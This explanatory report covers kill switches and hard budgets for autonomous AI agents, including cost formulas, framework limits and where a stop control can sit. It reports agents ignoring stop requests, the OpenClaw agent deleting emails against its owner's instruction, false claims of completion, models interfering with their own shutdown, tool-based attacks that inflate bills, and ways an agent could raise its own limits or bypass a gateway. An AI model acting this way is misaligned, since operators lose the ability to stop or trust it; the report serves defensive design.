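# Out-of-band kill switches and hard budgets for autonomous AI agents

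## What are kill switches and hard budgets for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it act through software tools over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork, often with nobody watching, and an agent runs until something stops it. A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person or system stop the agent and keep it stopped. A hard budget is a limit, set in advance, on things like the number of steps an agent may take, the money it may spend or the time it may use. When the agent reaches the limit, the system stops it or refuses its next call.

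The kill switch descends from the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine, and TechTarget, an information technology trade publisher, opens its guide to agent kill switches with that comparison. A factory machine is in one place and stops when its power is cut, but an agent has several parts, often on different companies' computers, and stopping it requires acting on one or more of them.

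### The agent cycle

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to process forty supplier invoices. For each one, the agent should enter the supplier, amount and due date in the ledger and move the file to the right folder. The agent's model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, carries out these actions. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as "read a file" or "add a ledger entry". The model replies with a request to read the first invoice. The harness reads the file, adds its text to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply is a request for a ledger entry. The harness makes the entry, adds the confirmation to the prompt and calls the model again. One model call and the tool calls that follow it make up a step.

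*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each reply from the model is either a tool request or a message to the user. The harness repeats the cycle until it receives a message with no tool request, which it treats as the end. In this plain form of the cycle, only the model's output determines when the work ends, and nothing checks the agent's usage against a budget. A single user request may trigger hundreds of tool calls before the closing message.

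The model usually runs on the servers of a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which charges for its use. The harness needs credentials to write in the ledger. These are the keys and passwords the accounting system uses to identify users and check their permissions. The agent may also start sub-agents, which take over part of the task (the invoices in German, say) and each run their own cycle. A run is everything from the start of the task to its termination, including the work of sub-agents. Someone who wants to stop the run can end the harness, cut off the model's replies or withdraw the credentials, but these have different effects. For instance, ending the harness on the office computer may leave a sub-agent running on another machine.

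### Tokens and what they cost

Providers measure text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Output tokens (the reply) cost more than input tokens (the prompt). Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Tool descriptions and results count as input, and some tools have an extra charge, such as one cent per web search. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for it at the output rate even though it is not part of the visible answer. OpenAI warns that counting input tokens does not predict how much output will follow.

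The cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps because the harness sends the whole prompt again at every step. If the invoice agent starts from a prompt of 2,000 tokens, and each step adds another 2,000, of which the model wrote 200, then step *n* sends 2,000*n* tokens and a run of *N* steps sends a total of 1,000 × *N* × (*N* + 1) tokens. At the Opus 5.5 prices, a run of 20 steps costs about $1.76, and a run of 200 steps costs about $162, roughly ninety times as much.

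Two techniques reduce this growth. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less to read it again. On Opus 5.5, reading cached text costs a twentieth of the normal input price, while storing new text in the cache costs a quarter more than that normal price. At these prices, the run of 20 steps costs about 36 cents and the run of 200 steps about $11, which is still thirty times as much. The cheaper kind of cache also lasts only five minutes, so it can expire during a slow tool call and bring back the higher price. The other technique is to shorten the prompt. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a long conversation with a compact version once it passes a set length.

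### Why a run needs a limit from outside

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. An operator who ends every agent run at step 150 doesn't need such a method, provided that each step finishes.

Without a limit, the operator depends on the model to judge when it has finished, and the model can keep going too long or stop too early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, calls the first failure "unbounded or idle execution", in which the agent keeps running, polling or consuming resources without meaningful progress. It calls the second "premature termination", in which the agent stops, abandons or defers the task before it is complete.

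An agent can keep acting after it has finished its task. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes an agent that was asked to create a new sheet in Excel. It created the sheet but failed to signal that it was done, and kept pressing the new-sheet control, adding extra sheets. An invoice agent with the same fault would keep entering the last invoice.

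Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long agents persist when they have good reason to stop. They took software repair tasks that an agent could normally solve and added obstacles that only a person with higher privileges could remove, such as read-only source files. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to know this, which was on average between the seventh and the eighth. Every run had a cap of 80 steps. Where the obstacle required outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered the decisive evidence, yet 33.5% used all 80 steps. Because the obstacles were staged, the figure doesn't estimate how often agents get stuck in daily use, but it does show that an agent can have the evidence that it should stop and still continue until the cap ends the run.

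An agent that is better at stopping on its own should exhaust its cap less often. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the cap fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, but the effect varied by model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. An operator who adds such a tool still needs the cap for the remaining runs.

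The opposite error, finishing too soon, is at least as common in coding work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine current models on chains of programming requests, each with a time budget of two to four hours, and graded the results with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent. Only 12% of the failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of them, the agent reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. Such reports were wrong 57% of the time, compared with a failure rate of 65% across all requests, so they were weak evidence of success. The grading was strict, since a request failed if it failed a single check. Reports of this kind were wrong 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% of the time for Grok 4.7.

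*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. On a set of everyday app tasks, where a database held the true state, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents built to announce that they were done. Models can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its maximum prompt length.

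Limits on steps or money don't help when an agent stops before the task is done. Catching that requires checking the result, which is easy for the invoices: there should be forty files in the right folders, forty ledger entries, and totals that agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an agent several independent stopping conditions. The run succeeds only when a verifier confirms that the goal has been met. It also stops if the agent reaches a maximum number of steps (typically 20 to 50), runs out of tokens, time or money, changes nothing for several steps, or hits an error that retrying can't fix, such as a missing password.

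### Budgets, signals and the trust boundary

The firm gives its invoice agent $5 for the evening. This is a hard budget if the system refuses the next model call once the money is gone. It is a soft budget if the system only emails the bookkeeper at $4, or adds a line to the prompt asking the agent to economise, because the agent can still spend more than $5. The same distinction applies to a cap of 150 steps, a midnight deadline, or a limit on an outside signal, which is a quantity that another system reports, such as the number of entries the ledger has rejected.

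Now suppose the bookkeeper sees invoices going into the wrong year and types "stop" into the chat. The word is added to the prompt, which the model reads at the next call. The model may reply with a closing message or with a request to file the next invoice. A stop request inside the text that the model reads is called an in-band signal, and it works only if the model complies. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) proposes a standard form for such requests, a line that a server adds to its ordinary output to ask an agent to halt. Munirathinam compares it to robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated visitors to keep away, and states explicitly that it is not a security boundary. For an agent that does not comply, Munirathinam points to killing the process, revoking the credentials and cutting the network connection.

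Those measures are out-of-band. The term comes from communications. *Out of band*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, applies it to information that travels through a separate channel. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* gives postal mail as one example and explains that an attacker who compromises the everyday channel does not automatically compromise the other one. For agents, the control must be separate from the model. It acts through a channel that the model neither reads nor writes, and it works without the model's cooperation. A "stop" button on a screen is out-of-band if it makes a separate system end the run, but in-band if it only inserts a sentence into the prompt.

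A control is separate from the agent if it is on the operator's side of the trust boundary, the line between components the agent can influence and those only the operator controls. The invoice agent has a tool that writes files on the office computer. If that tool can reach a settings file there with the line "maximum 150 steps", the agent can change the limit, so the file is on the agent's side. Storing the limit on a server for which the agent has no credentials puts it on the operator's side.

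Many designs put a gateway at this line. The gateway is a separate service, run by the operator, that all of the agent's model and tool calls must pass through. It can count steps and money, and it can check an external flag, a value such as "stopped" that the operator keeps outside the agent. Once the bookkeeper sets the flag, the gateway refuses the agent's next call, whatever the prompt contains. The model produces no more replies and the ledger receives no more entries, though a call that had already gone through may still take effect.

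### Three things people call a "kill switch"

In the narrowest sense, a kill switch ends one run. If the bookkeeper stops tonight's sorting, the sub-agents stop too, and the firm may start a new run tomorrow.

In a wider sense, a kill switch withdraws one agent's access everywhere. If the firm no longer trusts anything the agent does because an invoice contained hidden instructions, it revokes the agent's credentials for the ledger, the mail system and the model provider, and every run under that identity can no longer act. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, has a product policy named "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks a flagged agent identity in this way. The agent needs its own identity for this method to work properly. If it uses the bookkeeper's password, revoking that password locks out the bookkeeper too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*,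 Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents an identity separate from that of the person who launched them, permissions for the task at hand, and credentials that expire.

In politics, "kill switch" mostly means shutting down a model for all its users. If the provider withdrew the model behind the invoice agent, the agent would stop, and so would every other service that relies on that model. IT Brew discusses this disruption and the question of who would have the authority to cause it. A provider can refuse all requests on its own servers, but it cannot stop copies running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". The broadcaster DW reports that a bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order this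 kind of shutdown.

This report mainly covers two kinds of kill switch, one that ends a single run and one that withdraws a single agent's access. A firm can build either for the agents it operates without switching off the model for anyone else.

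## How do agent runs get out of hand, and which limit stops which failure?

People who lose money to a runaway agent sometimes report it publicly on GitHub, where many agent projects keep their code and users can file fault reports, known as issues. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched these issues and catalogued 63 confirmed overruns, dating back to 2023, from 21 open-source projects. Many of the projects are frameworks, ready-made harnesses that developers use to build their own agents.

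### The reported overruns

Khan selected agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a cost or token limit or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The catalogue includes 110 of the 167 candidates, each with a quotation from the issue. In 63 of them, a user described an actual overrun. The other 47 are supporting evidence, mostly cases where maintainers admitted that a spending limit was missing or broken, or where a user asked for one.

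A second person labelled the issues without seeing the original labels. The two raters agreed 89% of the time on the type of report (a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's admission or a feature request). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. Kappa was only 0.44 for the mechanism behind each overrun, so the counts for each mechanism are rough. The figure of 63 is also less certain than the 0.84 suggests, because it comes from a separate grouping that the second rater did not score.

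Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which the software keeps repeating a failed call and each attempt costs money. Another 22 concern faults in how a project tracks or reports cost. In 13, the text sent to the model kept growing. Twelve came from a framework whose overall spending cap was missing or had silently failed, and 11 came from sub-agents that spent in parallel. The remaining 25 involve stored data, images, and settings that a framework dropped without warning.

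Most of the losses are small. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the agent kept repeating the procedure that shortens long conversations. The largest loss, about $2,150, also came from a single user and makes up most of the catalogue's total. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but Khan found no case where the fix came before anyone lost money. This is partly a result of the method, since people rarely complain about cost unless they have lost money.

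The method also can't be used to estimate how often overruns happen. Khan chose projects partly because they had cost problems, and public issues leave out closed products and losses that companies keep private. Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, although only one person classified these. The number of catalogue entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan doesn't treat this as a sign of acceleration because the number of agent projects grew too. The catalogue does establish that teams working separately keep running into the same faults.

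### Loops with no working limit

For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that finds every path in an agent's code by which its output can lead to another model or tool call, and checks whether a fixed limit covers that path. The scanner flagged 74 loops without such a limit across 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

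That is less than 1% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The scanner reads only Python code written with eight frameworks, and the researchers found seven more unlimited loops that it had missed. The 68 loops could continue indefinitely, but the researchers didn't run the agents, so the study doesn't show how many ever did.

One example is in a virtual assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA publishes as a template. Whenever the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, so each prompt is longer than the last. Another project, LiteRAG, asks the model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the answer. In both cases the developers assumed that the model would soon produce something usable.

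The frameworks in the study offer limits, but developers leave them out, set them too loosely to matter, or put them in the wrong place. The NVIDIA loop runs inside a single function, so a cap on the harness's calls to that function would count one call, however many times the function called the model. Similarly, if an agent may take ten steps per run but an outer program keeps restarting it, the total number of steps has no limit.

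An outsider can set off such a loop without changing the code. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send the agent ordinary input, such as a document or a support ticket. If that input makes a tool fail every time, and the program retries until the tool succeeds, the owner pays for every attempt.

### Why long runs cost so much

The cost of resending the conversation at every step follows a simple formula. Suppose the first prompt has *s* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens. Step 1 sends *s* tokens, step 2 sends *s* + *g*, and step *k* sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*g*. Over *n* steps, the total input is

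*ns* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

In the previous section's invoice run, *s* and *g* were both 2,000. A coding agent with longer instructions might start at 5,000 tokens and add 2,000 per step. It would then send 725,000 tokens in 25 steps and 2.7 million in 50. At $4 per million tokens, without caching, the input costs $2.90 for 25 steps and $10.80 for 50, so twice as many steps cost 3.7 times as much. The cost per step rises from 2 cents at the first step to 41 cents at the fiftieth.

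With these numbers, the same formula gives 33 steps for $5 and 48 for $10. Doubling the budget buys only 15 more steps because each step costs more than the one before.

A large tool result costs more the earlier it comes in a run. If an agent reads a 40,000-token file at step 5 of a 50-step run, the harness resends the file in each of the 45 remaining steps, which adds 1.8 million tokens, or $7.20. Reading the same file at step 45 adds only 80 cents. Images can have the same effect when a harness puts them into the prompt as text. In one of Khan's entries, a single image overfilled the prompt by a factor of 31.

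With caching at the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, the 25-step run costs about 40 cents and the 50-step run about $1.03, provided the cache never expires. If the harness instead caps the conversation's length, the cost rises only in proportion to the number of steps once the conversation reaches the cap. Even then, an unattended agent that sends 100,000 tokens every 20 seconds spends $576 in eight hours without caching.

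### Deliberate attacks on the bill

Some attackers want a run to be expensive. Many agents use tools operated by outside parties, which they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered such tools so that their text led the agent to make a series of long, unnecessary calls before the tools returned the correct result, leaving the user with a much larger bill.

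The tests covered six models and 464 queries from two standard collections of tool-use tasks. On one collection, Llama-3.3-70B normally wrote 260 tokens per query. Under attack it wrote 81,830. At the Opus 5.5 output price, that would raise the output cost per query from about half a cent to $1.64. On 96.2% of queries, the agent wasted the tokens and still completed the task. Without the attack, it completed 98.1%. Across all models and tasks, output grew by a factor of 66 to 658.

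Checking the final answer doesn't reveal the attack, because the answer is correct. Two safety models, given the full record of every run, each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, and so did the agent's own model when prompted to look for suspicious behaviour. These monitors mainly check for harmful or off-topic content, and the wasteful calls looked like a required part of using the tool.

Hard budgets worked better. When Zhou and colleagues capped the tokens or tool calls in each session, the caps limited the maximum cost, but the attack still succeeded against most models and used up much of the allowance. A $5 cap therefore limits the loss to about $5 per run. If the attacker can cause a hundred runs, the owner also needs a cap on the total.

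The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. The experiments used a simulator with prepared tool responses, and each task needed only one tool. An agent that uses many tools might call the altered one less often or carry its long output through more steps.

### What each limit catches and misses

A step cap ends a retry loop in which the agent keeps calling a broken tool, and it needs neither a price list nor a clock. But it doesn't limit how much each step costs. The attack by Zhou and colleagues needed only about six tool calls, so a cap of 25 steps would not have stopped it. If a model accepts prompts of a million tokens and may write 16,384 tokens per reply, one step can cost $4.33 at the Opus 5.5 prices, and a 50-step cap allows up to $216. When Khan tested step counters against a small dollar limit, in experiments described in a later section, some runs spent more than ten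 times the limit.

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, so a limit of 50 steps doesn't limit an agent to 50 emails. A cap on tool calls does, and the operator can set a separate cap for each tool. If the invoice agent may make only 40 ledger entries, it can't keep entering the last invoice all night. A tool-call cap doesn't stop a loop in which the model calls no tools, such as the NVIDIA loop, which repeats when the model returns neither a tool request nor any text.

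A token cap limits the total input and output tokens of a run. It stops a run whose conversation keeps growing, and it also works for a model on the firm's own computers, where there is no provider bill. But output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the same cap can permit very different spending. The token count also leaves out charges for individual tools, such as web searches.

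A money cap counts these charges together and can cover sub-agents that use different models. It would stop both the long coding run and the attack meant to run up the bill, but it depends on correct prices. *Budget*, Docker's guide to limiting agents on its platform, warns that a model without a listed price adds nothing to the total. A firm that switches to such a model could set a $5 cap and still have no limit on its spending.

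A money cap also doesn't stop harmful actions that cost little. A command that deletes the ledger might take 50 tokens to write, which costs a tenth of a cent. Limits on steps, tokens and time wouldn't stop it either, but withholding permission to delete, or requiring approval first, would. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks and services, therefore pairs the budget for each level of autonomy with a list of permitted tools, independent checks and a way to undo changes.

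Time limits catch runs that spend little but never finish, such as an agent that checks every minute for a file that will never arrive. They work less well against fast spending. If ten sub-agents each take 50 steps of ten seconds, with the conversation growing as in the coding example, they spend $108 in just over eight minutes, well within a one-hour limit. If the system checks the clock only between steps, a tool that never returns can hold up the run indefinitely, so each tool call needs its own timeout. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, describes an error that can end a tool call when it exceeds its timeout.

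An external flag doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, so it can stop a run for problems that a count of steps or dollars wouldn't detect, such as invoices recorded in the wrong year. A monitoring program can also set the flag, for example after the ledger rejects three entries in a row. The flag can't prevent anything that happens before a person or program detects the problem, and a single deletion may be complete by then.

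### The first limit reached ends the run

Each limit misses some failures, so operators combine them and end the run as soon as any one limit is reached. An agent that has used all 50 of its steps must stop even if it has spent only half its money.

The table applies this rule to four runs, each limited to 50 steps, $5 and 30 minutes. Each run starts with a 5,000-token prompt, and input tokens cost $4 per million, with no caching. For simplicity, the costs exclude output tokens.

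| What happens | Steps taken | Time | Input cost | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool keeps failing, and each step adds 500 tokens | 50 | 17 minutes | $3.45 | Step cap |
| The agent reads long files, and each step adds 2,000 tokens | 33 | 11 minutes | $4.88 | Money cap |
| A tool is slow, and each step adds 500 tokens and takes 90 seconds | 20 | 30 minutes | $0.78 | Time cap |
| The agent deletes the ledger at step 3 and reports that it is done | 3 | 1 minute | $0.07 | The agent itself |

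In the second run, the next call would bring the total to $5.17, so the system refuses it. This assumes the system can calculate the price before the call, which is harder when the price also depends on the output. In the fourth run, the damage happens well before the run reaches any of the three limits.

A limit set far above what the other limits allow rarely stops a run. If the step cap keeps ordinary runs below $11, a money cap of $500 will almost never end one. Each added limit can also end a run that would have succeeded, so a long but legitimate task may need all of them raised.

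The combined rule has to cover sub-agents too. If each of ten sub-agents has its own $5 cap, the run can spend $50 without exceeding any cap. A shared $5 cap prevents this, as long as all the sub-agents draw on the same counter.

### Limits in current frameworks

Docker offers limits on money, tokens and working time, but none applies unless the developer sets it. The developer can give the whole run a budget and add named budgets for particular agents. Agents that use the same named budget share one total with each other and their sub-agents, which prevents the tenfold spending in the example above. The first limit to run out stops the whole run. A misspelled budget name causes an error at the start, so the agent doesn't accidentally run without a cap.

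Docker's time limit counts only the time the agents spend working, so leaving a session open over lunch doesn't use it up. This also means the limit can't guarantee that a run stops by a set time, such as midnight. Docker checks all three limits only between steps, so a run can exceed its budget by the cost of the step under way, and the time limit won't interrupt a tool that has started.

When a Docker budget runs out, the run ends, and the user must edit the settings file to allow more. When a run reaches the separate step limit, *max_iterations*, Docker instead prompts the user to choose whether to continue. That suits someone at the keyboard who can see that the agent is making progress, but if the user always agrees, the step limit never ends the run.

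OpenAI's kit calls a step a turn and limits the number of turns with a setting called *max_turns*. According to OpenAI's *Runner*, the kit's technical reference, a default applies if the developer sets no number. Tessl's *core agents*, which is third-party documentation, gives the default as 10. The invoice agent needs at least two turns per invoice, one to read the file and one to make the entry, so it would stop by the fifth of its forty invoices.

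When a run exceeds the limit, the kit raises an error and ends the run. The developer can instead supply a function that returns a prepared answer, such as a message that the task was too long. One user complained, in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, that the error left no way to retrieve work the agent seemed to have completed. The limit applies to each run separately, so if a program responds to the error by starting another run, the agent gets a fresh allowance.

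LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph, a set of operations with paths between them. Its *recursion_limit* caps the number of steps through the graph, and a graph that uses them up raises an error, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. The model call and the tool call are usually separate operations, so one pass through the agent's cycle takes two steps. A limit of 10 therefore allows about five passes in LangGraph and ten in OpenAI's kit.

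LangChain notes that a complex graph can reach the default step limit without any fault, and shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. At that setting, the limit does little to control cost. If half of the steps are model calls with prompts of 100,000 tokens, the run costs $200 without caching. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains how developers can keep partial results by having the program track the remaining steps and return what it has before the limit.

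AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents talk to one another, lets developers end a conversation after a set number of turns or when a message meets a chosen condition. A condition such as "the agent writes that it is finished" depends on the model, so it can't replace the turn limit. Hou and colleagues confirmed 22 unlimited loops in projects that use AutoGen. Their scanner treated a framework's default limit as sufficient protection, so it found no default covering these loops.

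Even a well-placed limit covers only the activity it counts. Docker adds up the cost of all messages in a session, but each new session starts from zero. A firm that opens forty sessions with a $5 budget each can spend $200. To hold the total to $5, it needs a counter that all the sessions share.

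## Why must the stop sit where the model cannot read or change it?

A shared counter can show that the firm has spent its $5, but something still has to stop the spending. If the only safeguard is a line in the prompt asking the agent to finish at $5, the stop depends on the model following that instruction. Operators usually need a stop when the model is already doing something wrong, and it may ignore the instruction too.

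A stop request in the prompt can fail because the model makes a mistake, such as miscounting the invoices it has processed. The harness may drop the request when it shortens a long conversation. Hostile text, such as a line hidden in an invoice that tells the agent to ignore earlier messages, can override it. The model may also understand the request but finish its task first.

### The OpenClaw inbox

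In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to sort her email. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her instruction, which asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version, and by Yue's account this removed her instruction. The agent then deleted or archived hundreds of emails without asking.

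Yue sent two differently worded stop orders from her phone, but the agent kept going, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She then ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent by ending its processes there. Krebs on Security (2026) also covered the case, and *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that speakers debated it on the main stage of a large technology conference in Barcelona.

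Compaction explains why the agent lost the instruction to ask first, but not why the later messages failed. The model may have read them and carried on, or the harness may have held them back until the current work was finished. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*, the bare word "stop" apparently makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. Yue's screenshots show her sending only variations of it. If the program itself recognises that word, OpenClaw had an out-of-band stop all along, but it shared a chat box with ordinary messages to the model. A person in a panic could easily type the wrong kind of message, a mistake that a separate button would have prevented.

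Afterwards the agent wrote Yue's rule into a notes file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware explains that text in this file survives compaction, so the agent should be less likely to lose the rule again. But the agent can edit the file, and the rule still works only if the model obeys it.

The whole account comes from Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledges that it might not be real. Even if it is accurate, one case can't show how often agents ignore their owners.

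### How often models obey a request to stop

Munirathinam measured this in June 2026, using the standard halt line described earlier. In the point-of-access tests, an agent had to log in to a server and check its free disk space. The login notice said that automated visitors were not allowed and should withdraw. Each of five models had 20 attempts.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, while GPT-4o withdrew 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, mostly produced garbled output and never connected. It saw the notice in only three attempts and ignored it in all three. Without the notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 attempts, so the notice caused the withdrawals.

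Milder notices had less effect. Agents asked only to go slowly behaved as they did with no notice, although the task often took a single command, so there was little to slow down. When agents were asked to acknowledge a warning and proceed, none did so in 100 attempts. An operator who relies on a soft budget is making a similar request.

A sentence in the prompt could also override the notice. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five attempts, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. GPT-4o may have been right to proceed, since an owner can authorise a visit. But it had no way to check the claim, and an attacker could write the same sentence.

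In the mid-task tests, agents ran a server health check that took about four commands. After the first or second command, they received an instruction to halt, either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 attempts and ran about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the instruction when it was in the command output, but acknowledged it every time it was in the conversation and finished the task anyway.

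These agents had little work left, so some may have been wrapping up rather than disregarding the request. Munirathinam counts wrapping up as non-compliance because the halt line said to issue no further commands. Continuing hardly matters when the task is a harmless health check, but it would matter if the remaining commands were deletions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts on the same task when the halt line was in the command output. It stopped more often mid-task than at login, while GPT-4o-mini stopped every time at login and never mid-task. An operator therefore can't assume that a test result from one situation carries over to the other.

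Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to the harness. A short piece of code scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the cycle before the next model call. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs that had a halt line and none of the 60 that didn't. When the models had to decide for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the code finds the halt line. The test shows that the code worked with six real models, but it doesn't measure how those models behave.

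The exact percentages probably don't hold for current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since released several generations of successors to their models from these tests. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 5, appeared only in the last test, where it stopped on its own in at most 5 of 20 runs. Each test also covered only one short task.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) planted halt texts in web pages to stop other people's agents. These texts are also in-band, and their success depended strongly on which model read them. Munirathinam cites other researchers who found that some models interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task.

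### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force faced a similar problem with human users. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it relied on the operating system to keep their data apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. Manufacturers had built those controls to contain accidents because they did not expect attacks from inside.

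*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) notes that the danger was smaller on systems that limited users to a few kinds of action than on those that let users write their own programs. Similarly, a coding agent that can run any command has many more ways to affect its harness than an invoice agent that can only read files and add ledger entries.

Anderson's study set out the idea of a reference monitor. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the mechanism that enforces a system's access rules. The system must invoke the monitor for every access, nothing the monitor controls may be able to tamper with it, and the monitor must be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

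For an agent, "always invoked" means that every model call and every tool call passes the check. The NVIDIA loop in the previous section broke this rule, because a cap would have counted its many model calls as one. A coding agent breaks it if it finds a provider's key in a settings file and calls the provider without going through the gateway. Calls made by programs that the agent starts need to pass the check too. If the agent writes a script that emails every supplier and runs it, refusing the next model call doesn't stop the emails.

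The agent must not be able to change the limit, the counter, the stop flag, the program that reads them, or the information that program relies on. For example, a gateway might give each run a $5 budget and identify the run by a label that the agent's computer attaches to its requests. An agent that can change the label can then get a new $5 budget whenever it likes, even though it can't change the limit or the counter. The gateway should instead identify the run from a credential that the gateway issued.

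The check can be small. Before each call, the gateway reads a flag, which may be "running", "stopped" or unreadable, and compares the call's highest possible price with the money left. Of the six possible combinations, only a "running" flag with enough money should let the call through. A programmer can test all six in a minute. Nobody can test a model this way, because its response depends on everything in the prompt. An operator can still use a second model to watch for suspicious behaviour and set the flag, as long as the code that acts on the flag stays simple.

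Even a simple check depends on larger components, such as the operating system and the network settings that force traffic through the gateway. An error in those components can let traffic bypass the check. Anderson also warned against adding security to a finished system, because its designers may have left paths that nobody remembers. An operator who adds a gateway to an existing agent should therefore first look for old keys and direct connections.

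### Where the control can sit

The table compares six places for a stop, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. "Yes" means the stop still works under the condition at the top of the column. The ranking is based on how each control is built, and Munirathinam's experiment tested only the harness. Each row assumes the operator has set up that control correctly and uses no others.

| Where the stop is | The model ignores requests | The agent edits files in its working folder | The agent runs any command under its own account | The agent controls its whole machine | A sub-agent runs on another machine |
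|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No | No | No | No | No |
| Variable in the agent's own code | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate process under another account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gateway holding the credentials | Yes | Yes | For outside calls | For outside calls | For outside calls |
| Network or host machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers that machine |

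Setting the limit as a variable in the agent's code is better than putting it in an instruction because a program does the counting, so the limit applies even if the model would have disregarded the instruction or lost it in compaction. But developers often keep that code in the folder where the agent works. A coding agent asked to find out why runs keep ending early might mistake the limit for a bug and raise it, and the next run would use the new number.

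Moving the check into the harness's own files, outside the working folder, prevents this. But the harness and the agent's commands usually run under the same user account. Operating systems generally let an account change its own files and end its own programs, so an agent with a command line can edit the harness, or shut it down while a script the agent started keeps running. A harness can also freeze while waiting for a tool and never reach its own check.

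A supervisor process running under a separate account can act even when the harness has frozen. The operator lets the supervisor end every program running under the agent's account, including leftover scripts, and gives the agent no rights over the supervisor. This protection fails if the agent obtains administrator rights, which normally override the separation between accounts. The supervisor also can't reach a sub-agent on another machine.

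A gateway that holds the credentials can cut off that sub-agent. The gateway checks the flag before adding the right key to each request, so the invoice agent's computer never has the keys to the ledger, the mail system or the model provider. Even an agent that takes over its whole machine still needs the gateway to use those services, and so do its sub-agents, wherever they run.

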